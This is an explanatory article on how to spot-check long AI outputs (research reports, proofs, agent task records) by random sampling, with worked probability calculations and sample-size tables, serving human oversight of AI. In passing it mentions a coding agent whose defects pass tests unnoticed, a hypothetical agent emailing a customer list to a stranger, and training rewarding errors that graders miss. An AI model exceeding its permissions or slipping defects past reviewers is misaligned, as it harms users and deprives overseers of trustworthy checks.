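# Spot-checking long AI outputs: how to sample the parts, and what a clean sample shows

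## What spot-checking a long output involves

Spot-checking a long AI output means judging a random sample of its parts to learn about the whole. The output might be a research report with hundreds of factual claims, a proof with dozens of steps, or the log of an agent, which is a program that carries out a task by itself through a long series of actions. One person cannot judge every part of such an output in an afternoon, but they can list the parts, pick some with a random number generator, judge those carefully, and work out what the results imply about the rest.

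The method comes from industry. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) worked out an economical way for a buyer to accept or reject an entire batch of goods after inspecting a sample. This procedure is called acceptance sampling. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the need to assure the quality of war material gave it a large boost during the Second World War.

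### Who spot-checks, and why

Software companies already have more AI output than their staff can review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI tools. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that reversal counts miss defects and incidents.

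In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of automated AI research to overwhelm human oversight long before the research becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They propose that independent auditors select individual pieces of research and question the people responsible for them, who must answer without AI assistance.

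The obstacle for reviewers of reports is the time and money it takes to check each claim. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that an AI-written research report can contain hundreds or thousands of claims, and that verifying one can take hours. They gave their experts 40 claims per report. Shorter answers to everyday questions are cheaper to check, but the cost still rises with length. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid annotators about $7.50 per claim to verify claims from scratch. At that price, checking all the claims in a 200-claim report would cost $1,500, and checking 20 of them would cost $150.

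People who read agents' task records routinely sample them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, describes reading every transcript in a large collection as impractical and recommends sampling. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop on web pages, researchers drew 200 episodes uniformly at random; one researcher annotated all of them and a second reviewed the annotations. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), human experts reviewed 3,487 of 34,767 recorded transitions, about a tenth, to test the labels an AI system had given those transitions.

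Mathematicians came under the same pressure in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 42% that came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The rest still need human readers. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) predict that people will not have enough attention to sort so many papers. Their deeper objection is that machine-made proofs bypass the process by which mathematicians come to understand a result. Spot-checking can help a mathematician decide which manuscript deserves a full reading, but it does not meet this objection, because a few sampled steps do not convey the idea of a proof.

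People also grade AI outputs so that developers can train models on the grades. Some of this grading already happens part by part. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a model's work and therefore need supervision at those steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses splitting a task that people judge badly as a whole into subtasks that they can evaluate more easily. Splitting also increases the number of judgements, so a grader with limited time still has to choose which parts to check. That choice matters more in grading than elsewhere, because if the grader misses an error and gives the output a good grade, training rewards the error.

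### Three running examples

Three invented outputs will serve as examples from here on:

- a report of 200 claims on 20 pages, ten claims to a page;
- a derivation of 64 steps;
- an agent's task record of 1,000 actions.

A *unit* is a part of an output that a checker can draw and judge separately, such as a claim, a step or an action. The *error rate* is the share of units that are wrong. If 10 of the report's 200 claims are false, its error rate is 5%. To take a *simple random sample* of n units, the checker draws n different units, with every possible set of n units equally likely.

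Some errors matter much more than others. A *critical error* is one that by itself makes the whole output wrong or harmful to use. In the agent's record, a command that deletes the wrong folder would be critical, but an unnecessary file search would not. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's answer to a question about whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. The answer included the false claim that there is normally a fee. Other information in it was correct, such as the number to dial, but a person who asked about the price still got the wrong answer.

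*Whole-output validity* is whether the output as a whole holds. A proof holds only if every needed step does. One bad step in the 64-step derivation is an error rate of 1.6%, but the derivation still fails unless someone can repair the step. The October release shows both outcomes. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that three papers were taken down over a sign error, while Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at the frontier. An author's confidence doesn't establish validity either. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts had by then rejected one attempt in which the company had earlier expressed confidence.

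### Two questions that need separate answers

A person who spot-checks an output may want to know either of two things:

1. What share of the parts is wrong?
2. Is there any critical error?

A random sample can give a rough estimate of a report's error rate. Suppose a checker picks 20 of the report's 200 claims at random and recognises every false claim among them. If 40 of the 200 claims are false, an error rate of 20%, about 97 out of 100 such samples will contain between one and seven false claims, giving estimates between 5% and 35%. If only 2 of the 200 claims are false, 99 out of 100 samples will contain none or one. The estimate is therefore usually good enough to tell a bad report from a good one.

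Suppose the report has a single critical error, such as a wrong figure on which its recommendation rests. With only one error to find, the chance that the sample includes it is the fraction of claims checked, here 20 in 200, or one in ten. The checker will therefore miss it nine times out of ten. Raising the chance of finding it to 95% would take 190 checks, almost the whole report.

One critical error in the sample is enough to answer the second question, so the checker can stop and send the report back. But if the sample contains no critical errors, the checker still knows almost nothing about the other 180 claims.

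A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the share of parts that are sound. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes (programs that write up doctors' consultations as clinical notes), used language models to search such notes for errors, and people then judged samples of the reported errors to see whether they were real. They confirmed 20 of 21 sampled findings, or 95.2%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from 77.3% to 99.2%. In a separate sample they confirmed all 12 findings, and the interval still reaches down to 75.8%. About 20 checks can thus show that most of the parts are sound, but they cannot distinguish one bad part in a hundred from one in ten.

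Whether to ask what share of the output is wrong or whether it contains a critical error depends on what the output is for. Acceptance sampling was developed around the first question, since a factory that buys ten thousand screws can throw away the few that do not fit. Similarly, a handful of false details among 200 claims will do limited damage to a reader who wants background on an unfamiliar subject. Someone about to act on a report's recommendation, or to build a second theorem on a derivation, needs to know whether there is a critical error, and a low error rate is a poor substitute for knowing that.

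An overall error rate gives every error the same weight, but an error in the direct answer to a user's question harms the user far more than one in a supplementary claim. Of the 1,913 claims in Niwa and colleagues' data, only 483, about a quarter, answered the user's question directly, and most of the others were supplementary. In both groups, about 22% of the claims that the evidence could settle as true or false were false.

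### Why the draw must be random

The arithmetic above assumes that the checker picked the 20 claims at random. Random selection gives each claim a known *inclusion probability*, the probability that it ends up in the sample. In a simple random sample of 20 claims from 200, this is 10% for every claim, regardless of where it appears or how surprising it is. This is why the checker can treat the claims they read as a guide to the ones they didn't.

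Reading the first two pages also yields 20 claims for the same effort, but the claims on those pages had a 100% inclusion probability and the claims on the other 18 pages had none. If the report opens with textbook background and does its calculations later, the opening may be nearly flawless while the later pages contain many mistakes. A reader could not tell this from the 20 verdicts. A larger sample chosen the same way would not fix the problem. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, collected more than two million replies to its election poll and still predicted the wrong president, because it had taken its names from magazine subscription lists and telephone directories that leaned heavily Republican.

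A checker who picks claims by eye does at least look all over the report, but tends to choose claims that look odd or concern familiar subjects. Nobody can say afterwards what chance an unremarkable claim on page 14 had of being among the 20, and the estimated error rate may be far too high or far too low.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows how much checking only suspicious claims can distort an error estimate. An automated verifier had accepted 14,274 claims in answers to cardiology questions, and an expert judged 100 of them without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Automated judges had disagreed over 11 of the 100, and 3 of those (27.3%) were wrong. The other 89 were drawn at random, and 2 of them (2.2%) were wrong. Checking only the disputed claims would have suggested that more than a quarter of the material was false. Pooling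 all 100 gives an error rate of 5%, which is also too high because disputed claims made up a larger share of the sample than of the whole collection. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gave an estimate of 3.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. This correction was possible only because it was known how each claim had been selected.

A checker who wants to find errors should select unevenly and look where errors are likely, and the disputed claims were a much better place to look. But the error rate in such a selection should not be taken as the rate for the whole output. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) reports a review of 87 of 1,125 agent records, consisting of all 14 that the software had left unverified and one from each of the remaining groups, and states that none of the resulting proportions estimates an error rate for the whole collection. Dubois and colleagues likewise suggest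 reading just the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them quickly, but they recommend this for getting to know the material and say that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

Drawing a random sample takes a few minutes. The checker numbers the report's claims from 1 to 200, uses a random number generator to pick 20 different numbers in that range, and writes them down before reading any of the claims. The checker then has to verify those 20 claims without substitutions, even though some will be tedious and one or two may need a paywalled source or an hour of calculation. If the checker swaps a hard claim for an easier one next to it, the sample is no longer random, and the claims that are hard to verify may well be the ones the AI system got wrong.

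## Dividing the output into parts and judging each one

A checker draws the sample from a list of units, called the *sampling frame*, so the sample cannot include an error in a unit missing from that list. To make the list, the checker must decide what counts as one unit and which statements to leave off.

### Listing the units

The natural unit for checking a report is a claim, meaning a statement that could be true or false on its own. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had AI agents write 1,440 investment memos and used software to turn each memo, including the figures in its tables, into a list of claims. Each entry holds the passage, its place in the memo and the type of claim, such as a current figure, a comparison, a stated cause or a forecast by management. Depending on the agent, 8% to 19% of the entries were statements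 that nobody could verify as facts. A checker should decide before drawing the sample whether to keep such statements on the list, because keeping them and counting them as correct lowers the error rate.

In a proof, a unit is one inference together with the earlier lines it relies on. Written proofs often compress several inferences into a phrase. If a line in the 64-step derivation reads "the other three cases are similar", the list of units needs three entries for it. A cited theorem needs an entry too, since its conditions have to hold.

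In a record of an agent's task, a unit is one action with its inputs and its result. The agent's own messages, such as "all tests pass", are claims and belong on a separate list. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a faulty state, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. Neither is visible when each action is viewed alone, so it helps to note which earlier results each action used.

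### How unit size changes the error rate

Suppose a report contains this invented paragraph:

> The Alder Street library opened in 1974, has two floors and holds 60,000 books. It closed for repairs in 2019, reopened in 2021 and now lends laptops. The city owns the building, employs its 14 staff and charges nothing for a library card.

The paragraph has three sentences, each of which contains three claims:

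| Sentence | Claims |
|---|---|
| 1 | The library opened in 1974. It has two floors. It holds 60,000 books. |
| 2 | It closed for repairs in 2019. It reopened in 2021. It lends laptops. |
| 3 | The city owns the building. The city employs its 14 staff. A library card is free. |

If the library really reopened in 2022 and everything else is right, one sentence in three is wrong (33%), but only one claim in nine (11%). If the library also doesn't lend laptops, the second error is in the same sentence, so the sentence rate stays at 33% while the claim rate doubles to 22%. If the second error is the number of staff, which is in a different sentence, the claim rate is still 22% but the sentence rate rises to 67%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the errors are spread across sentences.

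*DecMetrics* (2025) describes the same effect in automatic fact-checking, where dividing a text into a different number of claims changes its score. An error rate therefore means little without its unit, and error rates from two reports are comparable only if both reports used the same rule to divide the outputs.

Smaller units are easier to judge, but splitting too finely adds trivial claims ("the library has floors") that make the error rate look better. It can also change the meaning. If the library closed in 2019 for repairs, "the library closed in 2019" is true but misleading on its own. A workable rule is to split any unit that would otherwise be judged "partly true". Luo and colleagues' software labeled between 27% and 42% of claims "partially verified", meaning it could confirm the central statement but not every value or detail. Many of those claims could have been divided further.

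### Auditing an automatic claim extractor

Listing 200 claims by hand is slow, so checkers often have a language model do it. They then need to spot-check the model's list as well.

One part of this audit is to draw entries from the list and compare them with the original text. Luo and colleagues did this for 500 entries. The boundaries of the claim were right in 96% of them and the type of claim in 91%, and all 500 kept the intended meaning. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the original, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text.

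Drawing entries from the list cannot reveal claims that the extractor left out. To find those, the checker has to start from the text, as the two researchers also did. In the 200-claim report, the checker could pick four pages at random, write down every claim on them and look each one up in the extractor's list. If the checker finds 44 claims and only 40 are on the list, the extractor missed about 9% of the claims on those pages. The missing claims matter most if they are all of one kind, such as figures in footnotes, because the sample then provides no evidence about that kind. The checker should also remove duplicates from the list, since a claim listed twice is twice as likely to be drawn.

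### Errors that no single unit contains

Some errors escape even a complete list, and the checker needs to look for them separately.

Judging an output part by part can miss omissions, because the missing text is not there to list. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it, and gave the papers to AI review systems available between March and June 2026. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For instance, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that people also find omissions difficult because they have to recognise what is absent.

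People seem to look for gaps more often than AI reviewers do. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of instruction files for AI agents, missing content accounts for 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments. A person should therefore list what the output must contain before reading it, and then look for each item. The list for a proof would include the cases and assumptions it has to cover, while the list for a task record would include the changes the user asked for, to be compared with the final state of the files.

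Contradictions involve two units that may be many pages apart. The 200-claim report has 19,900 pairs of claims, and a random sample of 20 claims has only about a 1% chance of including both halves of a particular contradiction. At least one of the two claims must be false, so a checker who draws that claim may still catch it. But if each claim cites a source and the sources conflict, both can pass. AI checkers are only a partial remedy. The one in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 66.7% of planted formula mistakes but only 53.8% of planted cross-reference mistakes. Searching the text for each important number, name and definition is quick and shows all its occurrences together.

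A report can also answer the wrong question even if all its claims are true. Someone who asked what it costs to run a heat pump may get an accurate account of what it costs to install one. To catch this, the checker can write down the question the output answers, working from the output alone, and then compare it with the request. For a proof, the checker should compare the theorem proved with the one requested, word for word, because an extra assumption can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

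Finally, the conclusion may not follow from the claims. All nine claims about the library could be true without showing that it needs a third floor. To test this, the checker can assume that the claims behind the conclusion are true and look for a way the conclusion could still be false. Detailed writing can contain unsound reasoning. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether AI models could choose the sounder of two research proposals that differed by a single flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and they favoured specific, conventional proposals even when the flaw lay in those features.

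Actions can combine badly in a similar way. An agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. A checker can trace sensitive data through the whole record to see where it ended up.

### How much context a checker needs

A checker can't judge "It reopened in 2021" without knowing what "it" is, so each claim on the list should name its subject. The checker should also have the neighbouring sentences and the cited source. To judge a proof step, the checker needs the definitions and earlier lines it uses. To judge an action, they need the user's request, the agent's permissions and the results the agent relied on.

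The form of this supporting material can change what people catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to judge AI answers about science articles, of which about 30% were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by an AI model. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81%. But the AI explanations made people much more willing to accept an answer. The published accuracy and acceptance rates imply these approximate results:

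| Supporting material | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% |

Correct judgements were also faster with the paragraphs, taking 33 seconds on average against 46 with the full article. For answers that combined several pieces of information, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation and somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though the last difference could be chance. Short passages are therefore a reasonable default for checking simple claims, but checking a summary requires the whole source.

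### Whether a unit follows and whether it is true

Suppose that step 12 of the derivation makes a sign error and concludes that x = 3, when the right answer is x = −3. Step 13 squares x and gets 9. Step 14 adds 5 to x and gets 8. Both steps follow from step 12, but step 13's result is still correct, while step 14's is wrong because the right value is 2. A checker who asks "does this follow from what precedes it?" will count one error in the three steps, while a checker who asks "is this true?" will count two.

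The first question tests *local validity*. It suits proofs because a checker can answer it for a sampled step without redoing the earlier steps, and a proof holds if every needed step is locally valid. Truth matters more in a report because readers take away individual claims. A task record needs both verdicts. If an agent misreads a folder's name and then deletes the wrong folder, the deletion follows from what the agent had recorded, but it still removes the wrong files. The checker should choose the question before starting, or record both answers for every unit.

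A verdict of "wrong" also needs to include how serious the error is. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read entire AI-written proofs instead of stopping at the first error, because the first error is often minor. The experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix.

A claim can also be true without any support. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) studied a language model that could look up missing information but sometimes answered without doing so. Of the 21 unsupported answers in one experiment, 11 were right by luck and 10 were wrong. If a sampled claim is true but its cited source doesn't support it, the checker should record that separately, because the model may have made false claims elsewhere in the same way.

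### Measuring how well the checker checks

*Checker sensitivity* is the chance that a checker who examines a faulty unit recognises the fault. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound units that the checker wrongly marks as faulty. Assessing a checker requires both measures, because a checker who marks every unit as faulty has perfect sensitivity.

False alarms can outnumber real finds when errors are rare. In the 200-claim report with 10 false claims, a checker with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% who judged every claim would flag, on average, 7 of the false claims and 9 or 10 of the 190 true ones. Someone should therefore recheck each flagged unit before counting it as an error.

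The person running the check can measure both rates by taking units that someone has already verified, putting errors into some of them, and mixing these with the unaltered ones. The checker judges the mixture without knowing which are which. If they catch 14 of 20 altered units, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, though with so few units the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The share of unaltered units they wrongly flag gives the false-alarm rate. The altered units must come out before anyone uses the report or calculates its error rate.

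In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran such a test on 12 people with teaching experience, who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some ratings with wrong ones, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to count. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off on the five-point scale and 55% of those that were four points off. The study shows that careful people can miss more than half of the errors, but it is small and ratings of teaching are partly a matter of opinion, so a fact-checker's rates may be quite different.

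Checkers may not notice that they are missing defects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily spotted a defect when a test visibly failed, but when the tests passed despite the defect, they often missed it and still felt highly confident. A checker's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what share of defects they catch.

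Several details of the test affect the result:

- **Effort.** In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32% of faulty financial drafts when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. The test should allow the same time and tools as the real check.
- **Reasons.** A catch should count only if the checker names the actual fault, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls a "right-reason hit". When Kong and colleagues also graded AI models' explanations, the average success rate on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points.
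- **Frequency.** *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how rarity distorts people's judgement. A test in which half the units are faulty may therefore flatter a checker who will meet one fault in twenty. Mixing two altered claims into each sample of 20 keeps faults fairly rare, and after ten reports the checker will have met 20 of them.

Choosing the planted errors matters most and is the hardest part to get right. Litvak's first set was too easy to be useful, and Litvak doesn't know how closely the final set resembles the errors in real papers. *Tampered ML* treats its accuracy figures as optimistic, because real proposals can have several interacting weaknesses and no flawless version to compare them with. Sensitivity measured on simple planted errors is likely to overstate how many of the subtle errors in a real output would be caught.

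## How many parts to check to catch a rare error

The *detection probability* of a check is the chance that it finds at least one of the errors in an output. It depends on how long the output is, how many errors it contains, how many units the checker examines and how reliably the checker recognises an error. The calculations below start with a checker who recognises every error they read.

### The chance of finding at least one error

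Suppose 4 of the report's 200 claims are false and the checker draws 20 claims at random. The easiest route is to work out the chance of missing all four. The checker leaves 180 of the 200 claims unread, so the first false claim escapes with probability 180/200. If it does, 179 of the remaining 199 claims are unread, so the second escapes with probability 179/199, and so on:

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 = 0.654

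The checker misses all four false claims about 65% of the time and finds at least one about 35% of the time.

The general formula comes from counting samples. Let N be the number of units, K the number of faulty ones and n the number checked, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(N − K, n) of them contain no faulty unit. So:

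**detection probability = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)**

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric calculation. For a single error, the fraction reduces to (N − n)/N, so the chance of catching it is n/N, the share of the output that the checker reads. For 20 checks of the report, this is the one-in-ten chance from earlier.

Inspectors face the same problem when they look for infested plants in a shipment. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard issued under the international treaty on plant pests, gives tables of sample sizes. To have a 95% chance of detecting an infestation in a shipment of 200 units, an inspector must check 190 units if one is infested, 155 if two are, 105 if four are and 51 if ten are. The 95% is a convention. For an 80% chance, the inspector must check 160 units if one is infested and 30 if ten are. For a 99% chance, those numbers are 198 and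 73.

A sample that catches one error can still miss most of the others. If a report has ten false claims, a checker who reads 51 of its claims will find two or three of the false ones on average and miss the other seven or eight. That is enough to decide to send the report back, but not enough to repair it.

### How the sample grows with the output

The effect of length depends on whether a longer output contains more errors:

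| Units in the output | Checks needed if 5% are wrong | Checks needed if exactly one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 95 |
| 200 | 51 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 9,500 |

*(Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.)*

If 5% of the units are wrong, each draw has a 5% chance of hitting an error, however long the output is. For a very long output, the probability of finding at least one error in n checks is close to 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the error rate. This is the formula for sampling with replacement, where the checker can draw the same unit twice. At s = 5%, 59 checks are enough to give a 95% chance of finding an error in an output of any length. Shorter outputs need slightly fewer, because each correct unit the checker removes raises the share of errors among the rest.

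If a longer output has the same number of errors, the checker has to read more parts to find one, but roughly the same fraction of the whole. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the checker has to read about 95% of the output if it contains one error, 78% if it contains two, 53% if it contains four and 26% if it contains ten.

In the *rate regime*, errors are common enough that a longer output has proportionately more of them, and a few dozen checks will find one. In the *count regime*, the output has a handful of errors at most, and the checker must read a large fraction of it to find one.

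A rule such as "check 10% of everything" doesn't account for this difference. IPPC warns that sampling a fixed percentage gives a different level of confidence for each size of shipment. If 5% of the units are wrong, a 10% sample has a 66% chance of catching an error in the 200-claim report and a more than 99% chance in the 1,000-action record. If each has only one error, the chance is 10% for both.

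Always making 59 checks has a different weakness. It reliably exposes a 5% error rate, but 5% means 10 errors in the report and 50 in the agent's record. A record with a single disastrous action would pass 94% of the time. For the same reason, IPPC suggests that inspectors who care how many infested units get through set their limit as a number per shipment instead of a percentage, and for critical errors in an AI output that number is zero.

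### Why better models make errors harder to find

Suppose successive models write the same 200-claim report, and the number of false claims falls from ten to four, then two, then one. The number of checks needed to find a false claim rises from 51 to 105, then 155, then 190.

Beyond that point, most reports contain no false claims. If a model gets one claim in 2,000 wrong, and its errors are independent, 9.5% of its 200-claim reports will contain at least one false claim. Checking 20 claims in a report and finding no errors lowers that risk only to 8.6%. The reader's confidence then rests almost entirely on the model's track record rather than on the spot-check.

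Current models already produce long outputs that contain only a few errors. Luo and colleagues compared the claims in 1,440 investment memos written by four AI agents with the companies' official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent, yet between 37% and 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one contradicted claim. For three of the four agents, the memos with contradicted claims had about 1.5 of them on average, out of roughly 50 claims. If a memo has 50 claims and one is false, a person who reads ten has a 20% chance of finding it, and would have to read 48 to have at least a 95% chance.

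The fourth agent, Codex, had the highest share of contradicted claims but the lowest share of affected memos, because its errors were clustered, with about three in each affected memo. A buyer would rank Codex last by claim error rate but first by share of memos without a contradicted claim.

Luo and colleagues' figures probably understate the problem. People reviewed 200 of the contradictions the software reported and confirmed 188, so false alarms inflate the counts only a little. Missed errors could affect them more. The software may classify a claim about events after the reporting period as unverified, even when the memo's outlook depends on it. The paper describes an audit of the claims the software passed, but has placeholders where the results should be, so readers can't tell how many errors the software missed.

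*DealsFlow* (2026), a smaller study, found the same gap between claims and whole reports. Two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 reports from an AI system that screens start-ups for investors. They judged 93.3% of the claims to be at least partly supported, but 14 of the 20 reports needed a correction. Some corrections added important points that the reports had left out, which checking a sample of the claims could not have revealed.

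OpenAI's measurements show error rates falling over successive models. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, 12.7% of claims by the older o3 model were wrong, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 in each of five fields, including law and finance, when the model could browse the web. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes.

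Whole answers have improved more slowly than single claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged errors, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The gap was wider for the next model. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT 5.5*, found that its claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. When a model becomes more accurate but also makes more claims, the reader can be nearly as likely to meet an error as before and have more text to check.

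Some systems still make errors often enough for a small sample to catch them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined research systems built from several cooperating agents, and found mistakes in 71% of the sampled outputs from one system's researcher agent and 62% of those from another system's report writer. Progress is also uneven across tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages each one named did not exist. The best of the five did about as well as the best model from 2024. A sample of 60 to 80 package names from any of these models would very probably include at least one that does not exist.

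The regime also depends on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, the share of AI-written medical notes with a reported error went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. An output can therefore be in the rate regime for minor errors and in the count regime for critical ones. Twenty checks may show that a report often gets dates wrong and still miss the one wrong figure its recommendation depends on.

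### When the checker can miss what they read

Real checkers miss some of the errors in the parts they check. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an AI checker approved a sentence about how researchers had tested a system. The sentence named the right tests and grading method but put one test in the wrong category, a mistake that only the human checker noticed.

Let d be the checker's sensitivity. To catch a lone error, the checker must both draw it and recognise it, so the detection probability is d × n/N. At 70% sensitivity, checking 20 claims in the 200-claim report catches a single false claim 7% of the time, compared with 10% at perfect sensitivity. Even reading all 200 claims catches it only 70% of the time. Epidemiologists face the same limit. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that they would have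 to test every individual with a perfect test to be certain a population is free of an infection.

More errors give the checker more chances. If the checker notices or misses each error independently, a full reading finds at least one of K errors with probability 1 − (1 − d)^K. At 70% sensitivity that is 91% for two errors and 99% for four. For a partial reading, the sample might contain j of the errors, where j can be anything from 0 to K, and the checker overlooks all j with probability (1 − d)^j. So:

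**detection probability = 1 − Σ P(j) × (1 − d)^j**

Here P(j) is the hypergeometric probability that the sample contains exactly j errors, and the sum runs over every possible j.

*Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* (Brunner, 2020) applies this reasoning to shipments of salamanders that may carry a deadly fungus. If 3% of a shipment of 200 is infected and a skin swab detects 80% of infections, inspectors need about 98 swabs for a 95% chance of finding the fungus. With a perfect test, they would need 78. EU rules require inspectors to test every animal in shipments of up to 62. At 3%, a shipment that small would have only one or two infected animals, so sampling would spare inspectors almost no tests.

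IPPC's shortcut is to multiply the number of errors by the sensitivity and look up the result as if the checker were perfect. For ten errors and 70% sensitivity, the checker looks up seven errors and gets 69 checks for the 200-claim report. The full formula gives 73, so the shortcut slightly underestimates the checks needed. It doesn't work for a single error, because 0.7 rounds down to zero.

These formulas also assume that someone rechecks every flagged unit, so that no false alarm counts as a real error. If rechecking is impossible, the checker needs a method that allows for both false alarms and missed errors. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes one that sets a threshold for the number of positive results, instead of treating a single positive as proof.

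### Where to use a second reader

Suppose one reader has checked 20 of the 200 claims and a second reader has time for another 20. The second reader could repeat the same claims or take new ones. With a sensitivity of 70% for both, the chances of catching a single error are:

| Plan | Chance of catching a single error |
|---|---|
| One reader, 20 claims | 7.0% |
| Two readers, same 20 claims | 9.1% |
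| Two readers, 20 different claims each | 14.0% |

New claims are better for the second reader to check, because rechecking an old claim helps only if it contains an error the first reader missed. In general, with sensitivity d, checking a new unit is 1/(1 − d) times as likely to catch an error as repeating a check, which is more than three times as likely at 70% sensitivity and ten times at 90%. Repeating some checks is still useful, because disagreements between the readers show that at least one of them is making mistakes.

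Once every claim has been checked, any further check has to be a repeat. In a 200-claim report with a single error, two complete readings (400 checks) at 70% sensitivity catch the error 91% of the time. Reaching 95% would take another 127 checks, for a total of 527.

The 91% chance of catching a single error with two full readings assumes that the second reader's misses are unrelated to the first's. If some errors are hard for everybody, a second reading adds less. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the expert's sample contained five wrong claims, all of which one AI verifier had accepted. A second AI judge had rejected three of them. That overstates how well the second judge did, because disputed claims were overrepresented in the sample. Corrected for this, the published rates imply that the second judge caught only about a third of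 the errors the first had accepted. If a second reader of the 200-claim report did no better, two full readings would catch a single error about 80% of the time.

### Sample sizes for the three examples

The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one error in the 64-step derivation, the 200-claim report and the 1,000-action record. Where even a full reading falls short of 95%, the table shows the chance for a full reading instead.

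| Units (N) | Errors (K) | Perfect checker | 90% sensitivity | 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 61 | at most 90% | at most 70% |
| 64 | 2 | 50 | 55 | at most 91% |
| 64 | 4 | 33 | 37 | 48 |
| 64 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 23 |
| 200 | 1 | 190 | at most 90% | at most 70% |
| 200 | 2 | 155 | 173 | at most 91% |
| 200 | 4 | 105 | 117 | 151 |
| 200 | 10 | 51 | 57 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | at most 90% | at most 70% |
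| 1,000 | 2 | 777 | 863 | at most 91% |
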